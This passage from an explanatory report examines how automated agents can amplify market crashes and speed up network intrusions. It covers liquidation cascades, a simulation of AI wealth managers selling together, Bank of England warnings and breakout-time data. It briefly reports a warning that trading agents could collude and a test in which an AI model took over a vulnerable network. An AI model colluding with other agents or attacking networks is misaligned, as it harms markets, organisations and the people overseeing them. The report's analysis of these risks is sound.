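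With thousands of traders, a visible sale may be less helpful. Others may see it as a sign of trouble and rush to sell, and their combined sales can push the price down to the level that triggers liquidations. Whether early unwinding calms a market or starts a run depends on how many buyers there are. The two-trader model shows how observation can end a stalemate, but it does not show that observation would have prevented the October losses.

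#### Whether the selling fed on itself

The usual account of such a crash is a chain reaction in which forced sales lower the price and cause more forced sales. If each dollar of forced selling leads to $\kappa$ dollars more, the total is

$$1+\kappa+\kappa^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\kappa}$$

dollars for each initial dollar, as long as $\kappa$ is below 1. At $\kappa=0.8$ the chain multiplies the initial selling by five. At 1 or above, it would continue until it ran out of positions to close or something stopped it.

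*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) found that the chain on Hyperliquid was never close to self-sustaining. Its highest estimate of $\kappa$ that day was about 0.2, in the half hour from 20:50 UTC, up from 0.03 the day before. At 0.2, each dollar of forced selling leads to only 25 cents more in total. Across seven large crypto crashes, the amount of borrowing beforehand did not predict a crash's severity. Changes in the order book, where buyers had become scarce, were a better indicator.

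On this reading, the price fell steeply mainly because few traders were willing to buy, and forced selling added to the fall. The exchange's rules could still be harmful. Its emergency measures absorbed much of the selling, which may have kept $\kappa$ low, and the study could observe the process directly on only one exchange. Slower liquidations would have given buyers more time to arrive, but they would also have left losing positions open for longer and the exchange more exposed if the price kept falling.

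### AI wealth managers that sell together

A similar rush could start without borrowed money if many automated advisers follow similar rules. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated AI agents that manage savings for many clients. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli based the similarity of their market views on measurements of real models. Each agent checks its client's risk every day and trades immediately. Half sell when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve a client's shareholdings after a loss of more than 15%.

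Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed down share prices over five days. When agents managed 5% of the market, the drop exceeded 1.41% only 1% of the time. That threshold was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the one for older automated advisers, which had the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on different days for different clients. Their slow, staggered schedule had protected the market, though nobody designed it to.

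Kohli then tested several changes, each imposed on all the agents.

| Change | Effect on the agents' worst price falls |
|---|---|
| Spread each trade over 2 days | −10% |
| Spread each trade over 5 days | −24% |
| Spread each trade over 10 days | −36% |
| Vary the risk rules between agents | −52% |
| Cap the agents' trading when it becomes heavy | −35% |
| Combine 5-day trades, varied rules and the cap | −63% |
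| Use ten equally popular AI providers | No measurable effect |

Staggering works partly because new buyers have time to arrive. In a simplified version of the model, the market absorbs a fraction $\psi$ of any remaining imbalance each day, and spreading a sale over $H$ days multiplies its peak effect on the price by

$$\frac{1-(1-\psi)^H}{\psi H}.$$

With Kohli's value of 5% a day, this is about 0.90 for five days and 0.80 for ten. The reductions in the full simulation are larger, because a smaller price fall also triggers fewer sales by other agents.

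Staggering trades cannot remove the original reason to sell. When all the agents responded to volatility, spreading trades over five days reduced the worst falls by only 19%, because the agents were mostly reacting to the same bad news. Varying their rules reduced the falls by 65%. When all the agents instead sold after large losses, spreading trades reduced the falls by 34%, but varying the rules had no clear effect because the clients' different portfolios already triggered sales at different times.

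The choice of AI provider made no difference to market-wide falls because agents with different opinions mainly swapped one share for another. The choice did matter when one provider made an error. A false report lowered the market by 1.05% when it reached only the dominant provider's agents, about 80% of the total, and by 0.19% when it reached the agents of one of ten equal providers.

Clients did no worse on average when every adviser sold slowly. But an adviser that expects the others to sell over five days could gain by selling everything on the first day, before their later sales lower the price. A voluntary agreement to stagger sales might therefore fail for the same reason as other agreements to hold back. Kohli also leaves out professional traders who could anticipate the remaining sales. These traders might limit the price drop by buying, or worsen it by selling first.

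When Kohli replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market, the agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points. The combined remedy cut this to 2.5 points. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents sold earlier and bought back sooner, and the lowest point was no deeper. These replays are better evidence of which kinds of crash are dangerous than of how large a future crash would be, because nobody has yet observed such agents trading on this scale.

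#### The Bank of England's assessment

The Bank of England has become more concerned about these risks. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

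In her June speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She was concerned that agents reacting alike to the same trigger could amplify a crisis. The Bank is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden suggested that markets might also need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch for faulty AI models.

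Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported on the Bank of England's November assessment. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that even if every agent worked as intended, widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave banks and regulators less time to respond. The committee considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions still limited. In an October survey by the Bank and another UK regulator, 46% of financial firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

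These are warnings about what could happen. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) does refer to recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control agents and their interactions, but its summary links them to cyber and operational risks, not to a market crash.

### Who moves first in a network attack

Rivals in a market often react to the same event, whereas a network attacker usually chooses when to begin. The defender is the leader, because it commits in advance by installing security software, limiting what each account can do and separating parts of the network. The attacker, as the follower, can probe these defences for gaps and wait for a convenient moment, such as a holiday.

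Moving first helps a defender whose protection is good enough to send attackers elsewhere, but it hurts when the move reveals a weakness. Breeden notes that attackers can study a newly published security fix to work out what flaw it repairs, then use that flaw against organisations that have not installed the fix. A software company that publishes a fix therefore starts a race between its customers and attackers. Installing fixes too hastily is also risky. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers around the world.

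In a network intrusion, the attacker moves first and the defender has to respond. The attacker often starts with access to a single computer, then tries to reach other machines or steal an administrator's password, which may let it lock an entire network and demand a ransom. The defender has to notice the intrusion, decide whether the alarm is real, and cut off the attacker before the network is locked.

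#### Breakout times

Breakout time is the time between an attacker first gaining access to a network and moving to another machine or to an account with more privileges. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attacker began copying data out within four minutes. CrowdStrike linked the trend to AI and concluded that defenders need to work faster. The company sells the kind of defence it recommends, but it also sees many intrusions that others do not.

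Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, disputed this interpretation in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, September 2026). CrowdStrike's own figures show breakout times falling since 2021, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. AI could still have sped up the later decline, but Hutchins found little evidence that it did. Attackers often follow the same few steps, which a program could automate without AI.

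Fast automated attacks are also much older than language models. In 2003, the number of computers infected by a self-spreading program called SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins calculated that a model would need between 20 seconds and 4.5 minutes just to process a text as long as his article.

The average breakout time can fall even if attackers don't get faster, because it leaves out intrusions that defenders stop before breakout. Suppose three attackers would need 10, 30 and 50 minutes to break out, an average of 30. If defenders improve and stop the slowest one, the average falls to 20. Better defence could therefore explain some of the decline, but CrowdStrike's figures don't show how much.

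#### Reaction speed against hardening

Hutchins thinks it matters little why attackers are getting faster. In many organisations, one team examines alarms and another has to approve and carry out the response. If the second team takes 30 minutes, an attacker with a breakout time of 29 minutes reaches other systems first, even if an AI system recognises the attack in a millisecond. The outcome depends on the defender's whole reaction lag, and many AI products shorten only the time needed to detect the attack.

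Hardening a network reduces the need to win this race. If Windows keeps passwords in a protected area that other programs cannot read, an attacker that controls the machine can't steal them, however fast it acts. Giving every computer a different administrator password prevents one stolen password from opening the rest. Blocking unnecessary connections between employees' computers removes another way for the attacker to spread.

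Hutchins still recommends automatic responses to alarms that are rarely false. Software can immediately disconnect a suspicious computer and lock the account, with no need for a language model. Suppose an alarm is real with probability $p$. If the defender waits for a person, an attacker has an even chance of breaking out and causing a loss of $1 million. Disconnecting the computer costs $500 in lost work. Acting at once is then worthwhile if

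$$p\times0.5\times1{,}000{,}000>500,$$

or whenever the alarm has more than a 0.1% chance of being real. The defender can reconnect the machine after a false alarm, whereas it may be unable to undo a ransomware attack.

Hutchins cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model took over a deliberately vulnerable and undefended network in only three of ten attempts. Developers have released stronger models since, so the test does not show what AI attackers can do now. Breeden treated the same institute's findings as evidence of a step change in AI's ability to attack. But both also stressed basic security, and hardening a network matters more as attackers become more capable.

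#### Automated counterattacks

Disconnecting one's own computer affects few outsiders. Striking back at an attacker is riskier, because attackers often work through other people's machines. Suppose criminals take over a hospital's server and use it to break into a bank. If the bank's defence program counterattacked within seconds, it would hit the hospital. The hospital's defences might then treat the bank as the aggressor, and each side's program would have real evidence of an attack by the other.

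Identifying an attacker can take far longer than the 29 minutes before breakout, so an organisation that wants to retaliate within that time has to act without reliably knowing who attacked it. This is a form of the danger Schelling described, in which false alarms make each side quicker to attack. A defender can avoid it by automating only measures inside its own network and not acting against anyone else until it has identified the attacker.

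No public record appears to show an automated attacker and an automated defender escalating in response to each other. Large self-spreading attacks such as SQL Slammer and WannaCry are not examples, because the attacking programs did not escalate in response to a counterattack. Hutchins reports that AI-run attacks were still extremely rare in September 2026 and that nobody had established how AI defences would perform against them. Companies and governments keep many intrusions secret, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that none has occurred.

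### Why case reports cannot give rates

Incident records rarely show how often a failure could have happened, and they omit many failures. Eisen's group found the book-price loop only because someone wanted that book, and Eisen doubted that it was the only such loop. A loop that raised a price from $20 to $60 before reaching a limit would probably have gone unnoticed.

Suppose researchers know of 12 runaway pricing loops. That count alone doesn't determine how common the loops are. If people notice one loop in ten and a million pairs of programs are in use, the true rate is 0.012% of pairs. If people notice half of the loops and only 10,000 pairs are in use, the rate is 0.24%, or 20 times as high.

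News coverage makes the count even less reliable because, as Hutchins notes, an attack using AI makes headlines while ordinary fraud does not. The press spent weeks on PromptLock, supposedly the first ransomware powered by AI, which turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in a real attack. CrowdStrike found that attackers who use AI were 89% more active in 2025, but without the starting number of attacks, that could mean a few more incidents or thousands.

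Incident databases can also include events in which nothing went wrong. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry titled *Bank of England Stress-Tests AI Risks to UK Financial Stability* (2026), which states that no harm had occurred and lists the tests because of what AI might do in future. Such entries help track concerns, but counting them as failures would make AI look more dangerous as safety testing increased.

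Researchers could estimate how often the London speed races occurred because the exchange had recorded every message, including the failed ones. Operators of pricing, trading and security agents could keep similar logs of when each move was made, what the agent had seen beforehand, and whether anything went wrong.
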